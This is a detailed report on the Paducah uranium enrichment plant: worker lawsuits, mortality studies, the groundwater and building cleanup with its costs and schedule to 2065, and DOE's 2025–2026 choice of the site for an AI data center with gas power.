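In June 1999, before the story became public, employee whistleblowers and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued Lockheed Martin, whose companies had run the plant for DOE. They sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. They argued that the contractor had mishandled hazardous waste and hidden the mishandling while collecting federal payments. The Justice Department later joined the case. Lockheed Martin denied wrongdoing and settled in 2016 for $5 million, with no finding of liability.

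Workers who sued for their own injuries lost. In *Rainer v. Union Carbide*, they argued that radiation had damaged their DNA. The companies replied that the plaintiffs had no symptoms of disease and therefore no injury that Kentucky law recognized. A federal appeals court agreed in 2005, so a worker with measurable cell damage had no claim until an illness appeared.

Nearby property owners eventually won a more favorable legal ruling. In *Smith v. Carbide and Chemicals*, they argued that contamination had trespassed on their land and lowered its value. The companies answered that the amounts were too small to cause harm, and a federal trial court ruled for the companies. In 2007, the Kentucky Supreme Court held that owners can claim intentional trespass without proving actual harm, but must show an injury to recover more than a token sum. The federal appeals court then revived the case.

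### What the worker studies found

The main study of Paducah workers, *Mortality Patterns Among Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Workers* by Chan, Hughes and colleagues, appeared in 2010. It used personnel records to identify people who had worked at the plant for at least 30 days between September 1952 and December 2003. Of the 6,759 workers analyzed, 1,638 had died by the end of 2003, according to death records.

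A larger study, *Mortality in a Combined Cohort of Uranium Enrichment Workers* (Yiin, Anderson and colleagues, 2016), followed 29,303 workers from the three diffusion plants through 2011, 5,390 of them from Paducah. It included only people who had worked for at least a year without a break.

Both studies report standardized mortality ratios (SMRs), the number of deaths among the workers divided by the number expected if they had died at the same rates as Americans of the same age, sex and race. An SMR of 1 means no difference. The ranges in parentheses are confidence intervals. If a range includes 1, chance could plausibly explain the difference.

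| Cause of death | Deaths, Paducah | SMR, Paducah (Chan and colleagues) | Deaths, three plants | SMR, three plants (Yiin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1,638 | 0.73 (0.69–0.76) | 13,267 | 0.83 (0.82–0.85) |
| All cancers | 461 | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 3,530 | 0.87 (0.84–0.90) |
| Lung cancer | 146 | 0.72 (0.58–0.89) | 1,172 | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) |
| Lymphatic and blood cancers | 68 | 1.19 (0.92–1.51) | 362 | 0.91 (0.82–1.01) |
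| Non-Hodgkin's lymphoma | 32 | 1.43 (0.98–2.01) | 163 | 1.06 (0.90–1.23) |
| Leukemia | 24 | 1.11 (0.71–1.65) | 117 | 0.76 (0.63–0.91) |
| Multiple myeloma | 10 | 1.02 (0.49–1.87) | 69 | 0.98 (0.77–1.24) |
| Mesothelioma | Not given | Not given | 25 | 2.21 (1.43–3.27) |

For lymphatic and blood cancers, Chan and colleagues also give a wider interval, 0.85 to 1.61. The interval in the table is closer to what 68 deaths would produce at the 95% level.

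Paducah workers died at 73% of the expected rate, but working at the plant did not necessarily protect them. Seriously ill or disabled people seldom get industrial jobs, so workers tend to be healthier than the general population. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-worker effect. It can hide harm, because a group that starts out much healthier than average can lose some of that advantage and still die at a lower rate than expected.

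Comparing workers with one another removes much of this bias. But healthier people tend to stay in their jobs longer and so build up more exposure, which can make the exposure look less harmful than it is. The numbers in each comparison also become very small.

The comparison for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma rested on few deaths. Chan and colleagues divided white male workers into four groups by their internal radiation exposure, estimated from urine samples. The lowest group had one death from the disease, and the others had 7, 8 and 10. The second group's death rate was 9.95 times the lowest group's, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 81.26. One more death in the lowest group would have cut that ratio roughly in half. The ratio also fell as exposure increased, to 5.74 in the highest group, whereas one would expect it to rise if radiation were the cause.

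Deaths among security guards lend some support to the lymphoma result. Guards had 3.39 times the expected lymphoma deaths (1.10–7.91), although they normally had little exposure. All five who died of it had worked there before 1955, when guards still patrolled every building. But five deaths are too few to be conclusive, and the study compared many jobs and diseases, so some high ratios would have appeared by chance.

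TCE is another possible cause. Bahr, Aldrich and colleagues (2011), in *Occupational Exposure to Trichloroethylene and Cancer Risk for Workers*, studied the same workforce and ranked jobs by their likely exposure to the solvent. They found an SMR of 1.49 for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma (1.02–2.10), but it was 1.05 (0.52–1.88) among men in the most exposed jobs and 1.76 (1.09–2.69) among everyone else. This is evidence against a simple link with TCE, although the ranking relied on interviews rather than measurements and may have put some workers in the wrong group.

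Chan and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that the results strengthened the case for a link between low radiation doses and blood cancers. None of their overall SMRs for these cancers was statistically significant, and they found no clear pattern with dose. The larger study also found no overall excess of lymphoma or leukemia.

Yiin and colleagues did find a relationship between uranium dose and multiple myeloma, a cancer that starts in the bone marrow. The risk of dying from it rose by 292% for each milligray of radiation that the marrow absorbed from uranium inside the body (51% to 786%). The average marrow dose at Paducah was 0.20 milligrays. If the relationship holds there, the relative risk at that dose is

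1 + (2.92 × 0.20) ≈ 1.58

or 58% above that of an unexposed worker. Multiple myeloma is rare and caused only 69 of the 13,267 deaths at the three plants, so even a large relative increase would mean few additional deaths. The excess of mesothelioma is easier to explain, because asbestos causes most cases. Only two of the 25 deaths were among Paducah workers.

Neither study provides much evidence about plutonium. Yiin and colleagues estimated internal doses from soluble uranium alone, and the DOE investigators had already doubted that all the uranium dust at Paducah was soluble. Insoluble particles stay in the lungs longer. Both studies also lacked individual smoking records, which makes their lung cancer results hard to interpret. In Chan's study, men who had worked in the converter shop died of lung cancer at 1.99 times the rate of other white male workers (1.19–3.35), but chemical operators,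 who had the highest exposure to metals, had no increase.

The results make a large increase in deaths across the whole workforce unlikely, but they cannot rule out serious harm to a few dozen people who did the most contaminated work.

### What is known about residents

There is much less evidence about the neighbors. The May 2002 *Public Health Assessment* from ATSDR, a federal health agency, mapped TCE and technetium-99 in residential wells and examined how people could have been exposed. Such assessments estimate exposure and compare it with levels known to be harmful. They do not follow residents over time and count their deaths, so they produce no SMR to compare with the workers'.

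Such a study might not help much anyway. Chan and colleagues expected about 22 deaths from non-Hodgkin's lymphoma among 6,759 workers over five decades. If about 300 people lived in the water policy area (an illustrative figure), a similar rate would give

22 × (300 / 6,759) ≈ 1 death

Even if contamination had doubled the risk, researchers would expect only two deaths, a number that could easily occur by chance. Few households had contaminated wells, which limited how many people were exposed through them but also makes any harm to those people very hard to detect.

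### How far official assurances held up

DOE's record gives residents reasons both to trust its statements and to check them. After tests found solvent in private wells, DOE supplied clean water even where the contamination was below the legal limit. Its own investigators later published evidence that managers had kept information from workers. DOE's release of the 1960 letter about hazard pay also suggests that it was not intent on hiding its past.

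But it took a lawsuit and a newspaper investigation to prompt that inquiry, more than 40 years after managers first knew about the plutonium. Until the early 1980s, the federal agencies in charge of the plant mostly supervised costs, schedules and production. Some reassuring figures were also incomplete. The plant reported only two exposures above the limits because it had never separately measured doses to workers' hands and feet, and the estimates of uranium released to the air omitted unmeasured releases.

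A later dispute concerned DOE's investigation of whether some of Paducah's uranium cylinders might contain phosgene, a poisonous gas. GAO (2007) found flaws in the investigation and recommended that independent reviewers examine such investigations in future. DOE agreed that workers and the public were not at risk, but it denied that its investigation was flawed. In 2026, some McCracken County residents similarly asked for an independent environmental study of the new projects at the site (Niemeyer 2026, *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah's former nuclear plant*).

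## The cleanup: methods, results and remaining work to 2065

### Who decides

The Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for cleaning up Paducah, but it cannot choose the remedies alone. Since February 1998, its *Federal Facility Agreement* with EPA and Kentucky has combined the requirements of the Superfund law and the federal hazardous-waste law in one process. DOE investigates, makes proposals and does the work. EPA and the Kentucky Department for Environmental Protection review its documents, and disagreements can go to formal dispute resolution.

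Every year DOE sends the regulators a schedule. The most recent is the Department of Energy's *Site Management Plan, Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Paducah, Kentucky, Annual Revision* (2025). A full cleanup decision goes through these steps:

1. DOE samples an area and estimates the risks, which is called a remedial investigation.
2. A feasibility study compares possible remedies.
3. Within 45 days of EPA and Kentucky approving the study, DOE submits a proposed plan. The public can comment on it once the regulators approve it.
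4. DOE drafts a record of decision, the binding document that selects the remedy, within 30 days of the end of the comment period.
5. DOE designs the remedy and starts field work about 15 months after the record is signed.
6. Every five years, DOE reviews whether the remedy still works and still protects people and the environment.

The parties can also agree on quicker measures before a final decision, as they did with the municipal water line. The two systems that pump and treat the groundwater are officially interim remedies, although both have run for about 30 years. The last five-year review, in 2023, assessed 13 measures, according to a public notice from the Department of Energy. The next is due by April 2029.

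Disputes can hold up the work for a long time. In 2004 GAO reported that one had lasted almost two years, and that poor relations between DOE and its regulators were also slowing agreement on technical details. DOE's current strategy, called Decision 2029, tries to reduce the number of occasions for disagreement. It combines 51 separate remedy decisions into four:

| Decision | What it covers | Study due | Proposed plan due | Draft record of decision |
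|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Everything above ground | July 2026 | September 2027 | Early 2029 |
| Waste disposal | Where the cleanup waste goes | February 2027 | March 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Soil and sources | Soil, slabs, burial grounds, creeks, lagoons and undissolved solvent at C-400 | May 2027 | March 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Final sitewide decision | The plumes, the water policy, soil under the depleted uranium plant and any remaining risk | No date | No date | No date |

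The deadlines for the studies and proposed plans are enforceable. Most later dates, including those for demolition, are planning targets that DOE can change each year without showing good cause. Older enforceable deadlines for finishing parts of the cleanup, the last in September 2058, apply until the new records of decision are signed.

Fewer decisions should mean less paperwork, and DOE has used a similar approach at the Portsmouth plant, where the cleanup is 10 to 15 years ahead. But a dispute over one of the large documents could delay much more work than a dispute over one of the 51. DOE has kept a separate schedule for C-400 in case the combined decisions fall behind.

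### Pumping and treating the groundwater

Two systems pump contaminated water out of the gravel aquifer, clean it and release it to surface drainage. The Northwest Plume system works as follows:

1. Two extraction wells just north of the plant draw water from the gravel and send it through a buried pipe to a treatment building.
2. In an air stripper, the water meets a stream of air. TCE evaporates easily, so most of it passes into the air.
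3. Activated carbon captures the TCE before the air leaves the building.
4. The water also passes through columns of resin beads. Dissolved technetium carries a negative charge, and the beads take it up in exchange for a harmless ion.

The Northeast Plume system also has two extraction wells and uses air strippers, but has no resin columns. The figures in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Federal Facility Agreement Semiannual Progress Report* (2026). The concentrations and pumping rates are averages for July to December 2025.

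| | Northwest system | Northeast system |
|---|---|---|
| Began operating | August 1995 | February 1997 |
| Water treated through 2025 | 3.04 billion gallons | 2.45 billion gallons |
| TCE removed through 2025 | 4,079 gallons | 382 gallons |
| Pumping rate | 198 gallons per minute | 174 gallons per minute |
| TCE entering | 75.5 µg/L | 8.1 µg/L from one well, 43.6 from the other |
| TCE leaving | Below 1 µg/L | Below 1 µg/L |
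| Technetium-99 entering | 272 pCi/L | Not treated |
| Technetium-99 leaving | 39 pCi/L | Not treated |

The treatment clearly works on the water that reaches it. Both systems also ran more than 99% of the time in late 2025. How much they still do for the aquifer is a separate question, and the concentrations allow a rough answer. In those six months the Northwest system treated 52.5 million gallons, or about 199 million liters. A gallon of TCE weighs about 5.5 billion micrograms, so the system took in

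199,000,000 × 75.5 / 5,500,000,000 ≈ 2.7 gallons of TCE

The Northeast system added a little under one gallon. The two systems together now remove about 7 gallons of solvent a year, compared with an average of nearly 150 a year since 1995. Running both costs about $410,000 every six months, or very roughly $120,000 per gallon removed.

The decline is mostly a sign of progress. The water entering the Northwest system has averaged about 1,950 µg/L of TCE since the system started, 26 times the recent level. Badly placed wells are an unlikely explanation, because DOE replaced the original two in 2010 with two new ones to catch more of the solvent. According to ITRC, the system was then projected to recover more than 90% of the contamination flowing out of the C-400 area.

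Cost per gallon is also a poor measure of a system that now serves mainly to contain the plumes. ITRC credits the two systems with stopping the plumes from spreading and substantially reducing the contamination that moves toward the Ohio River. The area of resident- or business-owned land above water that exceeds the TCE limit fell from 137 acres in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Part of that drop may reverse, because concentrations near the edge of a plume are close to the limit and a small change can move the mapped boundary a long way.

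Tests of 12 residential wells in the second half of 2025 found no TCE above the limit, but DOE still treats the water policy as necessary. By March 2026, owners of 107 of the 114 habitable parcels in the policy area had signed agreements, including all the owners above the plumes. DOE checks the water bills it pays each month, because a sudden fall in use could mean a household has gone back to its well.

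Pumping can cause problems by changing the direction of groundwater flow. In October 2017 DOE began pumping from new Northeast Plume wells, closer to the plant's eastern edge and to higher concentrations of contamination. From 2018, readings in a line of monitoring wells rose or shifted, which suggested that the flow or the sources had changed. The readings triggered rules that the parties had agreed on in case the new wells drew contamination toward themselves. The parties adjusted the pumping rates and still review the readings every quarter. Technetium is a particular concern there because the Northeast system cannot remove it.

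DOE also wants to pump closer to the source in the Northwest Plume. A September 2024 memorandum recommended one or more new extraction wells near C-400, where each gallon of water contains far more solvent. DOE's *Paducah Cleanup Progress*, an older status page, gave 2025 as the installation date for the improved system. In the April 2026 version, DOE still described a new central treatment facility for this part of the plume as future work.

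### Treating the source at C-400

Pumping removes only solvent that has already dissolved. To get at the rest, DOE heated the ground at the southeast and southwest corners of C-400, first in a trial and then in two phases. The method, electrical resistance heating, takes advantage of TCE's low boiling point:

1. Workers place electrodes in the ground and pass a current between them. The wet soil resists the current and warms up.
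2. TCE boils at about 87 degrees Celsius, and at a lower temperature still when it is in contact with water.
3. Vacuum wells draw the vapor and steam to the surface.
4. Equipment above ground separates and collects the solvent.

The method suits silt and clay because fine, wet soil conducts electricity well. Pumping works badly in these soils. Gravel is harder to heat because fast-moving groundwater carries the heat away.

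| Method | TCE removed through 2025 (gallons) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping, Northwest Plume | 4,079 | 49% |
| Heating at C-400, trial | 1,900 | 23% |
| Heating at C-400, first phase | 535 | 6% |
| Heating at C-400, second phase | 1,137 | 14% |
| Pumping, Northeast Plume | 382 | 5% |
| Electric current and treatment zones, cylinder test area | 246 | 3% |
| Soil mixing, oil landfarm | 24 | Less than 1% |
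| Total | 8,303 | 100% |

Heating removed 43% of the total in much less time than pumping. The second phase ran for about 15 months in 2013 and 2014. At their recent rate, the two pumping systems would need about 160 years to remove as much.

The heating did not remove all the solvent. DOE and the regulators had split the second phase into two parts and carried out only the first. For the rest, DOE tested injecting steam to drive out the solvent and completed the test in June 2015. In 2017 the parties decided to clean up the remaining solvent along with the whole C-400 block, including the building.

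Since then DOE has mostly investigated. Its contractors drilled 112 borings, installed 18 monitoring wells and sampled the concrete at 32 places. The regulators approved the investigation report in December 2023, and DOE then did more sampling to locate suspected undissolved solvent north of the building. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Paducah advances plans for taking down, remediating C-400 building* (2023), the contractor expected in early 2023 that the record of decision would come in 2024. It is now expected in 2029. Even on the fallback schedule, field work would start in late 2030 and finish in 2037. DOE did no work on the final C-400 remedy between October 2025 and March 2026, and planned none for the following six months.

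The delay matters because the pumps have to keep catching dissolved solvent for as long as undissolved solvent remains at C-400. A more careful investigation may prevent another partial treatment, but DOE last treated this source directly more than ten years ago.

The smaller sources needed different methods. DOE used LASAGNA at a site where the plant had drop-tested UF6 cylinders. In this process, an electric current moves water through tight clay into zones that break down the solvent. At the oil landfarm, machines mixed the soil deep below the surface in 2015 to treat the solvent in place. Near the C-720 maintenance building, DOE has used bacteria since 2022 to break down TCE at one spill but has not yet chosen a remedy for a second.

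### Why the plume can outlast most of the solvent

The 8,303 gallons are an unknown share of the solvent that leaked, and even a large share would not guarantee clean water. The highest recent reading beside C-400 was 272,000 µg/L, and bringing that down to 5 µg/L means cutting it in half almost 16 times. A 90% reduction is only a little more than three halvings:

272,000 × 0.10 = 27,200 µg/L

That is still 5,440 times the limit.

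TCE concentrations in the water may fall by less than the amount of solvent does. A pool of TCE dissolves at a rate that depends on its area of contact with water, so a shallow pool can release almost as much as a deep one. Removing the top half of a pool therefore leaves the water beside it nearly as contaminated as before. The silt and clay still release solvent after the pools are gone.

This is also why engineers cannot stop the pumps as soon as the extracted water is clean. Concentrations often rise again after pumping ends, as more solvent seeps out of places the moving water had bypassed. DOE has left the long-term remedy for the dissolved plumes to the final sitewide decision, after the sources are treated. That order makes sense technically, but the most widespread contamination still has no final remedy or firm date for one.

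### Emptying and demolishing the buildings

Workers deactivate each building before it is demolished. They cut the power, drain oil and refrigerant, and remove asbestos and radioactive and other hazardous materials. In the process buildings, they also have to deal with uranium left in the equipment when enrichment stopped.

Some of that uranium is UF6, which reacts with moisture in the air. Workers let in moist air under controlled conditions to turn the UF6 into a more stable solid. Solid deposits are a different hazard, because a chain reaction can start if enough enriched uranium collects in one place. Crews find and measure the deposits by detecting their radiation through the metal, and remove them where necessary.

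Crews then have to remove the large converters. DOE began deactivating C-333, one of the two larger process buildings, in 2019, and built an area there for cutting up equipment in 2023. Crews finished the last of nearly 500 converters in January 2026 and moved on to C-337, the other large building. By April 2026 they were clearing obstructions, disconnecting converters and compressors, and treating the leftover UF6.

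Cutting up the converters in C-337 would take about three years if the building has a similar number of them and crews work at the same pace. That would leave some time before demolition, which DOE plans to start in late 2032. The two smaller process buildings will need similar work, but DOE's schedule does not yet have demolition dates for them.

Removing the refrigerant is a smaller but still substantial task. The cooling system used R-114, which damages the ozone layer and is a powerful greenhouse gas. About 2.5 million pounds remained in April 2026, down from about 3 million listed on DOE's older status page. DOE has also consolidated the site's four switchyards and replaced its large coal-fired steam plant, which reduces the cost of maintaining the closed enrichment plant.

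Most of the demolition so far has involved secondary buildings. DOE tore down a smelter in 2010, the plant that made uranium metal in 2013, and the feed plant in 2015. Several small structures followed. The main schedule is:

| Building | Planned start of demolition | Condition in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C-400 area | Late 2031 | Investigated; no final remedy |
| C-337 | Late 2032 | Deactivation under way |
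| C-333 | Summer 2036 | Converters cut up |
| Two smaller process buildings | No date | Awaiting full deactivation |

Crews will demolish C-337 before C-333, which will stand for about ten years after its last converter is cut up. C-337 houses 67 large transformers that once held PCB oil, each with a capacity of 1,400 to 1,700 gallons. Workers have drained and rinsed them, but their disposal still depends on rules to be set in the decision on the buildings.

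Demolishing a building will not complete the cleanup of its footprint, because the buildings decision covers only what is above ground. Slabs, basements, buried pipes and the soil beneath them fall under the soil decision, which has its own design and schedule. The AI campus's 785 leased acres are due to be fully built in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026). That is before DOE starts to demolish any of the four process buildings.

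### Where the waste will go

The site has one operating landfill, C-746-U, which takes solid waste under a state permit. Two older landfills next to it are closed. DOE has removed some of the most visible waste, including a heap of scrap drums known as Drum Mountain and the contaminated metal in the scrapyards.

Other waste is still in the ground. In 1995 DOE and the regulators chose a watertight cap for a uranium burial ground, C-749, to keep rain from washing contamination out of it. They dropped that plan the following year and have relied on monitoring and access restrictions since. DOE now intends to propose a final remedy for this and the other burial grounds as part of the 2029 soil decision.

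Demolishing the process buildings will produce far more waste than the site has handled so far. DOE can send it to disposal sites elsewhere or build a disposal cell at Paducah, a facility with a liner below the waste and a cover above it. A cell would avoid transporting very large volumes over long distances and would probably cost less. But it would leave radioactive and chemical waste at Paducah permanently, so someone would have to maintain the cover and monitor the groundwater for as long as the waste remained hazardous.

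DOE's study of the options went through two formal disputes, which the parties settled in February 2017 and February 2018. The regulators then approved the study, which concluded that an on-site cell was feasible, but their approval did not commit anyone to building one. Between 2024 and early 2026, DOE drilled and tested the ground at a possible location. It is now updating the study with the results, a new estimate of waste volumes, a more detailed design and revised limits on what the cell could accept. The update is due in February 2027.

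How hazardous waste will be treated before disposal is one of the more important open questions. DOE may seek to designate the cell as a corrective action management unit, a legal category for cleanup waste. Federal rules can allow adjusted treatment standards for such a unit, but DOE has to explain which contaminants matter most and why any change is justified. At a September 2025 meeting, the parties discussed the designation and tentatively agreed on how to treat and release radioactive wastewater from the cleanup.

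The schedule would be tight if DOE builds the cell. Site preparation would begin in late 2030, and a report certifying the first section of liner is due between April and June 2032. DOE hopes to place the first waste in it that year. But demolition in the C-400 area is supposed to start in late 2031, a few months before the cell could open. If the cell is late, DOE would have to store the debris, ship it elsewhere or postpone the demolition.

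### Converting the depleted uranium

The cylinders of depleted UF6 at Paducah can corrode or suffer damage, and escaping UF6 reacts with moisture to form hydrogen fluoride, a toxic and corrosive gas. A plant on the site therefore converts the UF6 into uranium oxide, a powder that does not react this way. It uses steam and hydrogen. The overall reaction is

3 UF₆ + 8 H₂O + H₂ → U₃O₈ + 18 HF

Conversion turns the uranium into an oxide (U₃O₈) and the fluorine into hydrogen fluoride, which has industrial uses. Each metric ton of UF₆ yields about 0.80 tons of oxide and 0.34 tons of hydrogen fluoride. The total exceeds one ton because the process adds water and hydrogen.

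Converting the UF6 to oxide leaves nearly as much material to store or dispose of as before. The enrichment plant's 4.5% setup would have produced 27.3 metric tons of depleted uranium a day. A year's output, in the form of UF6, would weigh about 14,700 tons and become about 11,700 tons of oxide and 5,000 tons of hydrogen fluoride. The oxide is safer to handle, but its uranium is just as radioactive. A planned laser enrichment plant could reduce the amount to convert by using some of the UF6 as feed.

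Conversion also affects when the rest of the cleanup can end, because DOE plans to deal with the soil beneath the conversion plant only after the plant has been shut down and dismantled. That soil work is part of the final sitewide decision. DOE's 2025 timetable has no end date for conversion, and a long delay could keep part of the site under cleanup even if demolition and groundwater treatment went well.

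### Cost and completion in 2065

In 2018, the Department of Energy forecast that the cleanup would finish in 2065 and cost about $17 billion. The department's *Paducah Lifecycle Baseline* states that the forecast draws on expected funding, agreements with the regulators and extra work identified since 2014. ABC News reports that the total includes dismantling the converters, removing refrigerant, demolishing the buildings and treating the groundwater.

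In 2000, DOE expected to finish the cleanup by 2010 for $1.3 billion, which GAO considered doubtful at the time. The current estimate is 13 times as high, and the end date is 55 years later. Not all of the increase was a forecasting error, because USEC was still enriching uranium in 2000 and the estimate DOE gave the public left out some of the most expensive work, including the eventual cleanup of the process buildings.

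The new forecast has its own weaknesses. In *Nuclear Cleanup* (2019), GAO examined the cleanup of all three diffusion plants and called DOE's estimate of the remaining cost, more than $28 billion, unreliable and probably too low. Even that estimate exceeded the balance of the fund Congress had set up for the work by at least $25 billion. GAO also noted that DOE had told Congress since 2007 that it intended to manage the three plants together. GAO made five recommendations for improving the effort.

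Later audits found similar problems elsewhere in DOE's cleanup program. In September 2025 GAO reported that the responsible office could not readily identify the scope, schedule and cost of cleaning up soil and old landfills at a dozen nuclear sites (Dabbs, 2025, *DOE can’t pin down costs, schedules for nuclear cleanups*). In March 2026 GAO again called for more accurate cost and schedule information, this time for the program's major projects. Both audits cover the wider program, so they are weaker evidence about Paducah than the 2019 report.

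DOE has responded to the delays at Paducah by changing how it makes decisions. Decision 2029, which borrows from the work at Portsmouth and Oak Ridge, is meant to speed up the cleanup and release land for other uses sooner. It could help with schedules and with coordination among the three plants, but it does not provide the missing money. Spreading $17 billion evenly over the years from 2014 to 2065 would require about $330 million a year, and Congress decides on the funding annually.

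The estimate may also be out of date. In April 2026 DOE was still using the date and total from 2018, although prices had risen and DOE had since reorganized the whole program. It had not chosen a disposal method for the demolition waste or a final remedy for C-400, and either choice could change the cost considerably. DOE plans to keep its cleanup contractor, Four Rivers Nuclear Partnership, until September 2030, partly to obtain the regulators' approval of the three main decisions (ExchangeMonitor's *Four Rivers Nuclear to receive extension into 2030* (2026)). DOE probably can't produce a more reliable estimate until the regulators approve those decisions.

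## From closure to the July 2026 selection

After the plant closed, local officials and DOE looked for companies that could use its land, power lines and water system. The main ideas before AI data centers involved uranium and nuclear power. DOE first formally invited proposals for data centers at Paducah in late 2025, when two companies were already planning new enrichment plants on or beside the site.

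### Reuse plans before the data center

The Paducah Area Community Reuse Organization, one of the local groups involved, looks for new economic uses for the site. In May 2023 the group, the city, the county, the chamber of commerce, the state energy office and DOE were partners in a three-day forum in Paducah on new nuclear development. The topics included siting, regulation, investment and workforce training, according to a flyer by ECA (2023), an association of communities near DOE sites. By June 2026 Paducah and McCracken County were seeking a "nuclear-ready community" designation and holding public meetings about it, according to the local public radio station WKMS (*Seeking nuclear-ready community designation, Paducah, McCracken County host educational meetings*, 2026).

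DOE has also been preparing a 209-acre parcel for new industry, according to summaries of the files for its *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. Separately, it asked companies how they would recover clean nickel from about 9,700 tons of ingots stored at Paducah. The ingots contain uranium, technetium and other radioactive elements. Nickel, the metal used in the enrichment barriers, is one of the few leftovers of enrichment that might be worth selling. Companies had to describe their safety measures and show that the work would make financial sense.

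Global Laser Enrichment plans a $1.76 billion plant just outside DOE's fence. It would be the first in the world to enrich uranium with lasers on a commercial scale, according to WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed around Paducah* (2026). Laser enrichment uses a small difference in the wavelengths of light that uranium isotopes absorb, rather than their difference in mass. A finely tuned laser can excite mostly the molecules that contain uranium-235, so the plant can then separate them from the rest.

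The company wants to use Paducah's depleted uranium as its raw material, because the old plant did not extract all the uranium-235. In the 4.5% setup, with 30.3 tons of feed and 3.0 tons of product a day, the share of uranium-235 in the depleted uranium was

(30.3 × 0.711% − 3.0 × 4.5%) / 27.3 ≈ 0.29%

or about two fifths of the natural level. The share in any given cylinder depends on how operators were running the plant when they filled it. Suppose that a laser plant starts with uranium at 0.29% and leaves 0.15% behind. For each ton of uranium at the natural level, it would need

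(0.711 − 0.15) / (0.29 − 0.15) ≈ 4 tons of depleted uranium

Three of those four tons would still be depleted uranium, with even less uranium-235 than before. The laser plant could make use of a large stockpile, but someone would still have to store, convert or dispose of most of it.

Some press reports, including Niemeyer's on the July 2026 announcement, mistakenly call this depleted uranium "spent uranium fuel." Depleted uranium is left over from enrichment, which takes place before fuel is made. Spent fuel has been in a reactor, where fission creates intensely radioactive products, so it needs heavy shielding and, at first, cooling. Some of Paducah's cylinders contain traces of impurities from recycled reactor uranium, but the recycling had already removed nearly all the fission products, so these cylinders don't contain spent fuel either.

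A Kentucky environmental legal group is challenging whether the federal government can provide the depleted uranium to Global Laser Enrichment. If the challenge succeeds, the company will need another source of uranium, and DOE's conversion plant may have more UF6 to process. The data center doesn't depend on the outcome.

The other enrichment company, General Matter, is a startup with ties to the investor Peter Thiel. In 2025 it leased land from DOE at the former plant, where it intends to produce fuel for small advanced reactors. The project would cost $1.5 billion, according to WKMS's *General Matter hosting community open house on Monday* (2026). The lease is the closest local precedent for the data center because DOE let a private company build its own plant on part of a Superfund site.

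### Four federal sites for AI

In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to promote American leadership in AI. That April, DOE listed 16 of its sites that might suit AI data centers and asked companies how to build and power them quickly. On July 24 it chose four of the sites: Paducah, Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. DOE then invited proposals for each site separately. The dates and areas in the table come from a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*.

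| Site | Invitation issued | Offers due | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 9, 2025 | November 7, 2025 | 44,000 acres |
| Oak Ridge | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 | About 245 acres in two areas |
| Savannah River | September 30, 2025 | December 6, 2025 | 250 to 450 acres, chosen from more than 3,100 |
| Paducah | October 31, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | About 785 acres |

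All four sites have a nuclear history. Perkins Coie sees the choice as a sign that DOE wanted AI companies to help revive the nuclear industry. A simpler explanation is that old nuclear sites often have what a data center needs, including government-owned land, a grid connection and water. Both could be true, and DOE's invitation for Paducah contains evidence for both explanations.

### What DOE asked for at Paducah

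DOE announced the Request for Offer on November 4, 2025, a few days after issuing it. Companies had three months to respond. DOE held an information day with a site tour on December 18, so a company that waited to see the land had six weeks to finish a technical proposal of up to 50 pages.

The government would provide the land, but companies had to fund, build, operate and eventually decommission their projects and arrange their own grid connections, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). DOE would provide some services on the site if the companies reimbursed it.

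The duty to decommission matters at Paducah because taxpayers are still paying to take down the previous big plant there. No one would have to carry out that duty for decades, and a developer could fail or sell the project before then. The public will be better protected if the lease requires the company to set money aside in advance.

Companies could make three types of offer: a data center with new power generation, the same combination built in phases, or an energy project alone. *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*, a DOE presentation from December 2025 (Akers, 2025), instead describes "three phases of development" that would include AI data centers and advanced nuclear power. This may be a condensed description of the three types of offer, only one of which involved phases.

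DOE clearly hoped for reactors. *Paducah data center solicitation issued by DOE* (Barber, 2025) reported that the land was available for nuclear projects and that DOE would consider small modular reactors (which companies hope to build largely in factories), even smaller microreactors, and advanced geothermal systems. DOE promised to look favorably on projects that combined AI with new nuclear power.

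DOE gave equal weight to four criteria:

- the project's likely success
- the company's experience and capabilities
- its budget and financing
- its plans for siting and for meeting regulations

To apply, a company had to be organized in the United States, have majority American ownership, and have a place of business in the country. Each company also had to pass a separate check for foreign connections and influence.

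DOE chose natural gas and batteries. This is less surprising given that none of the four criteria was about the type of power. A company proposing a new kind of reactor would also have found it harder to show that its project was likely to succeed and could get permits.

Speed was probably another factor. DOE wanted an "aggressive, yet achievable" schedule and expected a data center to take six to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build. New nuclear plants take far longer, as Perkins Coie noted in 2025. DOE doesn't appear to have published the losing offers or its scores, so it's unclear whether the department turned down a nuclear proposal or never received a good one.

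### Who would do what

NextEra and Brookfield joined with local utilities to compete for the site, according to Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published under the partners' name for the project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the winning plan at the old plant on July 29, 2026. Each partner has a separate role:

- **Brookfield** would lease the land from DOE and finance, build and operate the data center. The firm manages more than $1 trillion in assets.
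- **NextEra Energy** would build and own the gas plant and the batteries, and upgrade transmission lines.
- **Big Rivers Electric Corporation** would provide the electricity wholesale. It is a nonprofit cooperative owned by three smaller cooperatives in western Kentucky.
- **Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative**, one of those three, would be the campus's retail supplier. It has more than 23,000 members.
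- **Paducah Power System**, the city's electric utility, is a "community supporter." The partners haven't given it a part in supplying the campus.

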